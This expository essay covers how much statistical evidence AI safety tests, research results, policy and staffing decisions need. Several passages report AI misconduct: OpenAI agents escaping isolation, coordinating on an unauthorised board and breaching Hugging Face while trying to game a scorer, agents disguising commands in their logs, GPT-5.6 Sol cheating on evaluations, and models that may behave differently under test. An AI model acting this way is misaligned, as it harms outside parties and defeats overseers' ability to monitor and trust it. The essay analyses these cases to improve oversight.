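A safety claim often takes the form "this system fails less than once in a hundred uses". To test it, a laboratory can start from the highest failure rate that the decision maker would tolerate. If the true rate is *r* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials with no failures is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%, so the laboratory needs

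$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same bound. If one trial fails, the laboratory needs a much larger test, because it has to rule out rates that would plausibly produce either no failures or one.

| Rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
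| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

*CORE-RL* (2026), which presents a method for certifying AI systems trained by trial and error, gives a similar progression. Showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5% takes 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

Good systems often fail the smallest possible test, so a larger one is sometimes better. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% limit, has only a 74% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. If the laboratory plans 473 trials and allows one failure, the system's chance of passing rises to 92%, and the risk of approving a system at the 1% limit is still about 5%. The extra 174 trials are worth running if rejecting a good system would be expensive.

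If the grid assistant had given one unsafe instruction in its 300 simulations, the bound would have risen from just under 1% to about 1.6%. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often the operator will use the assistant. In a control room with 200 incidents a year, a rate just under 1% could mean almost two unsafe instructions a year. If the operator could tolerate only one every ten years, the limit would be one in 2,000 incidents, and supporting it would take 5,990 trials with no unsafe instructions.

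Halving the tolerable failure rate roughly doubles the number of trials required. A limit of one in a million requires about three million trials without a failure, so decisions with limits that low need other kinds of evidence.

### What the bound assumes

The calculation treats each trial as an independent, random draw from the conditions the system will face. But the laboratory may have produced its 300 incidents by making small changes to 30 basic scenarios. If the assistant handles every version of a scenario the same way, the laboratory has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5%.

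The mix of incidents also matters. If only ten of the 300 simulations involved ice storms, ten clean results are compatible with an ice-storm failure rate as high as 26%. The overall bound could still be correct if ice storms are as rare in operation as in the test. But an operator may well rely on the assistant most in an ice storm, when a blackout would also be most dangerous. A laboratory can set a separate limit for ice storms and simulate enough of them to test it.

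*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists three conditions for inferring from a safety test that a system is safe in use. The test has to be large enough, its inputs have to represent those in deployment, and passing has to reflect a real property of the system instead of skill at passing tests. Running more trials helps only with the first condition, so it doesn't help if a model recognises the test and behaves differently in it.

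*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) raises a similar concern about statistical bounds on whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task. It identifies the main risk as people presenting these bounds as unconditional safety claims, although the bounds depend on assumptions that audits don't test. A usable statement of the grid result would therefore give the 1% figure together with the version of the assistant, the source of the incidents and the definition of an unsafe instruction.

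The confidence level of a 95% bound is how often the method gives a correct bound when all the assumptions hold, not the probability that the claim is true. Getting a probability that can be compared with *A*/(*A* + *B*) also requires a judgement about how likely the claim was before the test.

Kaur's method shows how far a clean test should move that judgement. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is either 1%, which is too high, or 0.5%, which is acceptable, and both seem equally likely at first. The chance of 300 clean trials is about 4.5 times higher at the acceptable rate, so the probability that the assistant is acceptable rises from 50% to 82%. That would be more than enough for following a research lead, but it is far below the 99% needed for release in the earlier example. Reaching 99% would take 913 clean trials, or more for a sceptic who started with a lower probability.

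A more revealing test can achieve the same with far fewer trials. Kaur's illustrative example is a procedure that exposes a dangerous system 90% of the time and wrongly flags an acceptable one 10% of the time. One clean run cuts the odds that the system is dangerous by a factor of nine. A standard set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to do this if it had to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. For the grid assistant, such a procedure might use false sensor readings that mislead weak systems but not strong ones. The laboratory would first have to show that the procedure separates the two. If it flagged safe and dangerous systems equally often, a clean run would not help determine which kind the assistant was.

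### Why the rate comes before the test

If a laboratory chooses the tolerable failure rate after seeing the data, it can call almost any clean test a success. After 29 trials without a failure, it can report a failure rate below 10%, and after 299 it can report one below 1%. Both statements may be correct, but neither shows that the rate is low enough for the decision.

Srivastava therefore requires the limit to be set before the test, based on the organisation's tolerance for risk. The evidence supports the claim only if the upper bound is at or below that limit. If the bound is higher, the claim stays unresolved. The test has not shown that the system is unsafe, but nobody may treat it as safe. With a limit of one in 2,000, the 300 simulations leave the grid claim unresolved even though the assistant made no mistakes.

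The laboratory also has to decide in advance when it will stop testing. Suppose it plans 299 trials, sees one failure and extends the test to 473, because the table allows one failure at that size. This gives a system with a 1% failure rate two chances to pass, and raises the probability of wrongly approving it from about 5% to 7.6%. Rerunning the original test until it shows no failures is worse, because the same system has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

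Some methods let testers check results during the test without this problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes one for failures that testers have not seen before. The method calculates an upper bound on the probability of such a failure and updates it after each trial. With high probability, the true value stays below the bound throughout the test, so testers can stop as soon as the bound drops below the limit. They still have to set that limit beforehand.

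### When more evidence is worth waiting for

More evidence is useful only if it could change the decision. Even a perfect test can't save more than the expected loss from the best choice available now, which is

$$\min\{(1-p)A,\; pB\}$$

In the release example, suppose one unit of loss equals a year of benefit from the system. Holding back a safe system for a year is then a loss of 1, and releasing a dangerous one is a loss of 99. If the system is 98% likely to be safe, the best choice is to hold it back, at an expected loss of 0.98. A month of conclusive testing would delay the benefits by a month, a loss of about 0.08, so the test is worthwhile if it isn't too expensive to run.

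If the system is 99.99% likely to be safe, releasing it has an expected loss of only about 0.01. The same month of testing would then lose more than it could save, even before counting the price of the test. Evidence is worth most when the probability is close to the threshold, because the organisation then has the most to lose from choosing wrongly.

Real tests are imperfect, so they are worth less than this limit, and they can be expensive. Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year cancer study with 200 rats. With 50 rats at each dose, such a study cannot detect a one-percentage-point rise in cancer. Larger groups would reduce both false alarms and missed cancers, but toxicologists can rarely afford them, so they have to choose which error to risk more often.

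The harm from delay also depends on whether the system is in use during the test. Waiting postpones the benefits of a grid assistant that is still in the laboratory, but if the assistant is already opening breakers when a warning arrives, it could cause a blackout while the study continues. The operator can switch it off during the study, and needs little evidence to justify doing so if staff can do the work themselves for a few weeks.

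### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments face the same choice when they decide whether to regulate AI. Many researchers and officials want strong evidence of a risk before governments adopt rules that are costly or hard to reverse. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), an article by seventeen researchers, takes this position on "highly committal" policy. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of earlier computer systems.

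There is a good case for this. A badly aimed law can block useful products and still miss the real danger, so *A* may be large. The probability is also disputed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them against.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence can block protective policy and make evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and many researchers have worked for technology companies or received funding from them. A government that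 waits for evidence from these companies and researchers will tend to overlook risks that nobody has studied or disclosed.

The absence of past disasters is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. By the zero-failure formula, nine flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Industries have also used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues cite the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, in which companies exaggerated the scientific doubt. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that today's calls for more evidence are wrong, and some of the people making them have no product to protect.

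The strongest part of the paper is its distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, such as a ban on releasing certain models. Process rules govern how they go about it, such as requirements to register large models, report serious incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence and cost much less.

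This fits the threshold formula. A needless registration form does little damage, so *A* is small and even a modest chance of serious harm justifies the rule. A needless ban does more damage, so a ban requires a higher probability of serious harm. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, since the seventeen researchers call for registries, incident reporting and monitoring too. Casper and colleagues complain that the article gives regulators no particular role in these measures.

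The argument assumes that process rules impose little burden. Casper and colleagues call the burden of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, and they point out that leading developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding items on the paper's list of 15, such as risk assessments. However, they don't measure the burden. Registering a model might take an afternoon, while an independent risk assessment could delay a release by months, so each item needs its own estimate of *A*.

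Mistakes in *B* also do a lot of harm when the threshold is low. Suppose a government hears 100 separate warnings, each with a 2% chance of being true. If a needless restriction does 1 unit of harm and an ignored danger does 99, restricting all 100 systems does 98 units of harm on average and ignoring all the warnings does 198. The government should restrict them all, even though about 98 of the restrictions will be unnecessary. But if an ignored danger really does 20 units of harm, ignoring all the warnings does only 40 on average, and restricting all the systems does more harm than good.

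## Evidence for internal use and research priorities

A Level 1 result needs only a short written record. It has five parts:

- the conjecture, with a label that marks it as one
- what the team tried, including what failed
- known weaknesses
- conflicts of interest
- what nobody may use the result for

The label, the weaknesses and the conflicts match what Navaie asks for in ECAISA's exploratory tier. The last part comes from another of the code's principles, which has researchers state what a claim does and does not imply. Navaie doesn't require this for exploratory work, but adding it takes only one sentence and makes it harder for a colleague to quote an internal figure in public.

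The team choosing between three grid assistants might write this as its whole record: "We think assistant A gives fewer unsafe instructions than B or C. We ran 300 simulated incidents on each, after discarding an earlier set because the scoring script crashed. The incidents are variations on 30 scenarios, only ten involve ice storms, and we did not count brief overloads as unsafe. One of us used to work for A's developer. This record should not be used to approve the assistant for a control room."

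A list of weaknesses is more useful than a paragraph about them, because the next team can test each item and cross it off. Such lists are rare. In Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations substantively, but a separate audit of eight papers found almost no structured lists of assumptions, unknowns and failure modes.

If an AI system did part of the work, the record should cover that too. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues, 2026) suggests noting the tool and its version, what researchers used it for, how they checked its outputs, and which ones they accepted or rejected. Although written for astronomers, this advice isn't specific to their field.

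An AI agent's own log is not enough evidence for these decisions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined logs from OpenAI agents that had attacked another company. In about 7% of the logs it evaluated, an agent had disguised some of the commands it ran. The disguises METR saw were all small in scale, but a team that relies on such logs should keep a copy that the agent can't edit.

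METR, which evaluates AI models, also shows how to declare a conflict of interest. It took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR adds that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions. Knowing this helps readers judge how much to discount the findings, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

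### Why weak evidence is enough

Suppose a team has 100 ideas, of which 10 work. Its test passes a working idea 80% of the time (80% power) and a useless idea 5% of the time (a 5% false-positive rate). The team then repeats the test independently on the ideas that passed.

| Stage | Working ideas left | Useless ideas left | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| After one test | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
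| After one repeat | 6.4 | about 0.2 | 97% |
| After two repeats | 5.1 | about 0.01 | 99.8% |

One test is enough to exceed the 33% threshold from the earlier example, in which a false lead wastes two weeks and missing a working idea loses four. Repeating the test would save the team about nine weeks of work on useless ideas, but it would also reject 1.6 working ideas, losing more than six weeks. The repeat is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less than about a day per idea.

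The same 64% is a poor basis for a larger commitment. If a laboratory funded a two-year programme for every idea that passed once, more than a third of the programmes would pursue something that doesn't work. For the release decision that required 99% certainty, even the 97% after one repeat is too low. A second repeat meets the requirement, but by then the tests have rejected almost half of the team's working ideas. That loss is reasonable when the aim is to avoid a dangerous release, but too large when choosing next week's experiment.

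These figures depend heavily on what share of the ideas work. An AI system can try thousands of variations with little effort, and most of them may be useless. If 10 ideas in 10,000 work, 8 of them will pass a single test along with about 500 useless ones, so fewer than 2% of the ideas that pass actually work. In that case, the team should repeat the test before pursuing any of the ideas that passed.

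The repeat also has to be independent. If a fault in the scoring script caused half of the false passes and the second test uses the same script, those ideas will pass again. About 73% of the ideas that pass both tests will then work, rather than 97%. None of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot cited an independent check of its central claim.

### Promotion gates

A team that tests many ideas also has to decide which results later work may build on. If it picks the highest score, small tests have an unfair advantage. For example, an assistant with no mistakes in 10 simulations would replace one with a single mistake in 300, although the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% for the first and 1.6% for the second.

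*From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent this. In its system, Praxist, AI agents run experiments in rounds, each building on earlier results. Every result has a label showing how far it has been tested. "Smoke" means a quick check that the experiment runs at all, and "scout" means a partial test. Higher labels cover a complete scored run and several stages of replication.

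Results at the smoke and scout stages stay in the record and can prompt further tests. But a gate keeps them off the shortlist that later rounds build on, however high they score. The gate also rejects any result without the required stage label. By default, the shortlist holds the two best results that pass the gate, plus one more for each extra measure the task specifies.

Praxist keeps failures in its record as findings. If an attempt fails because of a data-processing error, later agents can look up the error and avoid repeating it. Praxist also records whether a run was valid separately from its score, so a high score from an invalid run counts as a sign that something went wrong.

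This gate is low, because one complete scored run counts as mature evidence even if nobody has repeated it. In the screening example, an idea that passed once still had a 36% chance of being useless. That risk is acceptable when choosing the next experiment, but a laboratory that wants to use the same gate for budgets should set it at the first replication stage.

Praxist's results are weak evidence on whether the gates themselves help. Praxist won medals in 60 of 75 machine-learning competitions, against 55 for the coding agent Claude Code, but each system attempted the set only once and they ran on different language models. In five engineering case studies, the developers did not always apply the full scheme. In two, they ranked results on a single measure without sorting them by status. In the rocket-landing and trading studies, they chose the final product after the run from outside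 the group of confirmed results, and they disclose this. A team can follow its gates throughout a project and still bypass them when it picks what to report, so the gates should cover that choice too.

Li and colleagues' audit of the competition entries provides a better argument for recording which results built on which. They found nine tasks in which the best attempt came from a contaminated chain of earlier attempts. They replaced each chain with a clean entry, which lowered the medal in four of the nine tasks. Without a record of which earlier attempts each entry built on, they would have had trouble telling which entries to remove.

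### The hazard of the experiment itself

A short record and a weak test are enough only if running the experiment can't hurt anyone, because an experiment can do serious harm before it produces any result to grade.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI uses such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards its products need. But the model most involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so that model's scores were mainly for internal use. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and, in these tests, separate from one another.

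The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

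Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many were stuck, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board during the incident were among the 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They looked for ways to cheat instead. OpenAI emphasises that they were searching for solutions online, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They gained nothing by it. Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

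Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the board, and the tests resumed after repairs.

Pausing the tests for a few days would have done little harm, so by the threshold rule even weak evidence justified a pause. But a promotion gate might have held back the May observation as preliminary. Gates should apply to claims that something works, while a sign that an experiment is going beyond its limits should go straight to someone who can stop it.

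OpenAI has since changed its rules in that direction. It quarantined the research model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and delayed its largest training runs. It is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

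It also now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests, during all trial-and-error training and evaluations that involve tools. This requirement applies whatever the purpose of the test.

By the same principle, an experiment that could act on outside systems gets its own consequence level, based on what it could do, even if its result is only for internal use. The grader asks the ladder's three questions about the decision to run the experiment. In OpenAI's case, the agents were good at breaking into computers and were going to work for days without supervision, so the answer to the Level 4 question was yes. The 300 grid simulations are at Level 1 if they run on a computer with no outside connection. If the team connected the assistant to the live control network to give it more realistic data,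 and it could send commands there, the run would be at Level 4, even though the team only wanted to choose between three assistants.

Isolation lowers this grade only if there is no connection at all. OpenAI's test machines could reach an internal service for installing software that had internet access. The company had tested this arrangement, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. The restrictions on the service were therefore a safeguard and do not lower the grade.

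Safeguards can also interfere with the test. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the test infrastructure. But laboratories often run the test to learn what a model can do without safeguards, and they can't learn that by testing only with the safeguards in place.

Outside monitoring is more compatible with the measurement, because it does not have to change the model's instructions or tools. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make a monitor better at spotting this behaviour.

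Grading experiments this way will slow some research. OpenAI reports significant costs and delays from its new controls, and much research with AI agents needs some connection to other systems. Laboratories can avoid some of this burden by running small experiments on disconnected machines. When they can't, the Level 1 record needs a sixth part, such as "The result is Level 1, but the run is Level 4 because the agents can attack software and the installation service reaches the internet. The security engineer on duty can stop it at any time."

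## Evidence for public claims, budgets and staffing

At Level 2, the people who rely on a result usually did not produce it. A finance director or a journalist can't tell from a published figure which tests the team dropped, so the short internal record is no longer enough. The team has to add six things:

- an analysis plan that it writes before seeing the data
- a report of every planned test, including those that found nothing
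- an uncertainty interval around each main figure
- the materials that another group would need to repeat the work
- a check of how far the figure moves under other reasonable modelling choices
- a review by someone outside the team

Navaie already asks for a plan, full reporting and replication materials in the ECAISA tier for research claims. The other items draw on METR's practice and on older rules for government and bank models. Nobody has tested the six items together.

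The plan stops a team from picking the analysis that gives the most favourable result. Suppose a method is useless and the team analyses it in four independent ways, each with a 5% false-positive rate. There is about a 19% chance that at least one analysis looks like a success, but if the team publishes only that one, readers will think the risk was 5%. For the grid assistant, a one-page plan would give the number of incidents, the rule for stopping, and whether a brief overload counts as unsafe.

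Full reporting protects readers from the same error when the disappointing results come from separate tests. Such reporting seems to be uncommon. Only one of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot met the standard for complete reporting, though the sample was small and one person did all the scoring.

For most Level 2 decisions, the reviewer can be a colleague from another department whose budget doesn't depend on the answer. The reviewer should get the plan and the data as well as the report, because the report alone doesn't show what the team left out.

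Some results come from a single long trial, for which an interval means little. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. One success shows that the task is possible, but not how often an agent would manage it. For trials like this, Kapoor and colleagues recommend releasing the agent's logs, documenting each intervention and reporting costs. Anyone who budgets from the result needs the cost breakdown, because 97.5% of the roughly $1,000 spent went on checking whether Apple had finished its review, and only $25 went on development.

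### METR's time horizon

Many public claims and budgets depend on how fast AI is improving, and much of the evidence comes from METR. Kapoor and colleagues observe that decisions about funding, regulation and safety investment increasingly rest on measurements like METR's time horizon.

METR records or estimates how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

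The curve gives the probability of success on a task of length *t* as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a March analysis, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 at just under 12 hours. The same curve puts its 80% horizon at only about 70 minutes. A manager who needs four successes out of five should plan around the shorter figure.

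METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the horizon as a measure of task difficulty, though people often take it to be the time a model can work alone. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, the paper notes. The human times come from people who were new to the task, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who knows the project may need much less time.

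In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warns that not every task shorter than a model's horizon should be delegated to it. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Horizons also vary by type of work, and those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

### How far the figure moves

METR did its March analysis after correcting a mistake in the fitting procedure, which had included a penalty that made the curves slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. METR then tried other defensible choices, which is the sensitivity check that Level 2 requires. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were as follows.

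| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Unpublished tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

METR is very unsure about the adjustment for task lengths, so the lower figures are not necessarily better. Most of the alternative figures fall within the published uncertainty intervals, which often reach a factor of two in each direction. But someone who saw only the headline figure would not know that a reasonable analyst could have reported less than half of it.

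Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9 when METR counts it as succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes, although it actually failed some of them. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper. Including many very long tasks would limit this effect by constraining the other end of the curve.

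METR's current task set has few long tasks with measured human times. When METR expanded the set in January, 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those. The other 26 have estimated times. According to the March analysis, about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours might take four. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, and METR calls any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. A February progress report by METR (2026) already described the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models succeed at most of it.

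Replication is also only partly possible. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can refit the curves. But it keeps about 85% of the tasks private so that developers can't train models on them, which means outsiders can't rerun most of the tests. The published tasks raise the same concern about training. Leaving them out cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can move the result.

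### Three values for one model

In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup, where cheating means exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depends on how an analyst treats such attempts.

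| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR trusts |

More than one of these rules is defensible. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure is right if the model cheated because it couldn't do the task, but it understates the model's ability if the model could have solved the task honestly. Excluding these attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks.

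An analysis plan would have fixed the standard rule in advance, so no one could choose between 11 and 270 hours afterward, but it wouldn't have made the 11.3-hour figure reliable. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A public claim at Level 2 should likewise give all three values and explain why they differ.

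The conditions of access matter too. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and says it didn't change any conclusions because of the review. Still, it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

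Anthropic went further in November. It let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such a table is a reasonable substitute when a team can't release its materials, because readers can at least see how much they are taking on trust. But they still can't repeat the analysis, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. When setting its budget, an organisation should give such a finding less weight than one it can check.

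### The audit of forecasting evidence

Forecasts add another step by extending a measured trend to a future date. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public record did not support his planned analysis, so he instead audited the record up to 12 August 2026.

Predicting capability from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, requires measures of both for the same systems. Of the 62 AI systems in the audit, only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, which measures capability. Developers of closed models, which they offer only as a service, often don't disclose compute, and the audit has no compute figure for any closed model from 2026. All 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon.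 A trend fitted to the seven systems would therefore describe an older and unusual group.

The evidence also comes from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative events in the audit, mostly benchmark results, 52 (73.2%) come from METR's time horizon programme. Costa calculates that the record is about as diverse as one with 1.85 equally large sources. The 52 results share tasks and methods, so they can all be wrong in the same direction. If METR had overestimated the length of its longest tasks, every recent model would look more capable than it is.

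Changing to a new version of a test can also distort forecasts. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both its original task set and the expanded one, and found that a doubling on the old set corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A forecaster who joins the two series without adjusting them could therefore mistake the change of test for faster progress. Seven models are too few to determine the relation precisely, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31 models.

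Costa acknowledges the audit's limits. He chose the systems for the analysis he originally planned, so the sample is not a census. That analysis used METR's horizons, which probably raises METR's share of the events. The 73.2% is METR's share of the material behind one kind of forecast, not of all AI measurement. His choice of systems is less likely to explain the shortage of systems with both figures, because he was looking for such systems.

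He wants forecasters to report the exact target, the benchmark version, the model's tools and computing budget, the missing data and the overlap between sources. They should also commit in advance to a test of the method against later results. Most of this fits the six Level 2 requirements, but a useful addition is to state how many independent programmes the data come from, since twenty points from one programme can look like twenty confirmations.

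### What a budget can rest on

The direction of the trend has much better support than any single value. METR's January note still supports the long-run slope, because horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude and a twofold error in one model's estimate barely changes it. This evidence is enough to justify a trial of coding agents, or funding for new tests every few months.

METR's time-horizon trend is a poor basis for fixing headcount two years ahead. The data since 2019 give a doubling time of 196 days, which would mean 13-fold growth in two years. The doubling time is 131 days (48-fold growth) with the data since 2023, and 89 days (nearly 300-fold) with the data since 2024. These estimates differ mainly in the starting year, since all three use the January task set wherever METR had results from it. A laboratory that planned around one of them would have to explain why it had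 not used the others.

Evidence from an organisation's own work is more useful for staffing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed real research tasks inside the company. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by kind of task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

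These rates are well below what benchmarks suggest. METR's curve for Opus 4.6, a model from February, predicts about 60% success on a six-hour task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data like OpenAI's to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He has a good case about the current level of ability, but the comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ and no outsider has checked OpenAI's own estimates. OpenAI's rates also at least doubled in seven months, so its data support the claim of rapid progress, though from a lower starting point.

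METR's newest benchmark tasks are closer to real work. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's capability measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. A manager could reasonably expect agents to take over more coding while people continue to decide what is worth building.

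Even a well-measured success rate doesn't give the number of staff an organisation needs. Suppose a task takes an engineer *T* hours. An agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the engineer spends *c* hours instructing it and checking its work. If the agent fails, the engineer does the whole task. The average time saved is

$$pT - c$$

If instructing and checking take one hour, an agent with OpenAI's October success rate of 46% saves an average of 23 minutes on a three-hour task. At the March rate of 23%, it loses 19 minutes. If instructing and checking take only half an hour, the October saving rises to 53 minutes. The saving depends on checking time, which time horizons don't measure, as well as on the success rate. The formula assumes that the engineer catches every failure, so real savings may be smaller.

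At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. Over 220 working days, that comes to $528,000. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but a customer might pay close to that. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. That shows how highly they value the agents, but it doesn't measure what they produce with them.

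A laboratory that wants to replace half of an eight-person engineering team with AI agents could therefore start with a three-month trial on its own tasks. The plan would define success, set the sample size and require engineers to record the time they spend checking the agents' work. The laboratory could leave vacancies open during the trial and decide about permanent cuts when it ends. If the agents perform poorly, it can still fill the vacancies, whereas dismissed engineers may have found other jobs. A research programme that rests on one passed test should also get its funds in stages, because in the earlier screening example an idea that passed one test still had a 36% chance of being useless.

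### The US peer-review bulletin

Long before AI, governments had to decide how much checking a consequential analysis needs. On 16 December 2004, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued rules for reviewing government science. Bolten (2004) sent them to the heads of all departments and agencies in *M-05-03, Peer Review*. OMB (2005) announced in the Federal Register that most of the requirements would apply from 16 June 2005.

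The OMB bulletin has two classes of scientific information. One, "influential scientific information," will have a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private decisions. Agencies must have it reviewed, but they have broad discretion to choose the kind of review by weighing its benefits against its costs. A letter asking a few experts for comments may be enough.

Highly influential scientific assessments are the stricter class. An assessment is a synthesis of evidence, which usually needs judgement to bridge gaps in the data. It belongs in this class if it could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, if it is novel, controversial or precedent-setting, or if other agencies have a significant interest in it. COGR, an association of American research universities, complained that this final wording seemed to widen the test.

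For these assessments, the agency generally has to use reviewers from outside its staff. COGR reported that an earlier draft of the rules already required the panel to be "sufficiently broad and diverse". The agency also has to reply in writing to the panel's report, and where feasible it lets the public see and comment on the draft assessment.

If an agency forecasts how many workers AI will displace, and Congress might use the forecast to set a retraining budget of $600 million a year, the forecast would fall in the stricter class. At $200 million a year, it would fall below the dollar threshold but would probably still qualify as novel or controversial. That second criterion matters for AI because nobody can reliably estimate the effects of many AI forecasts in dollars.

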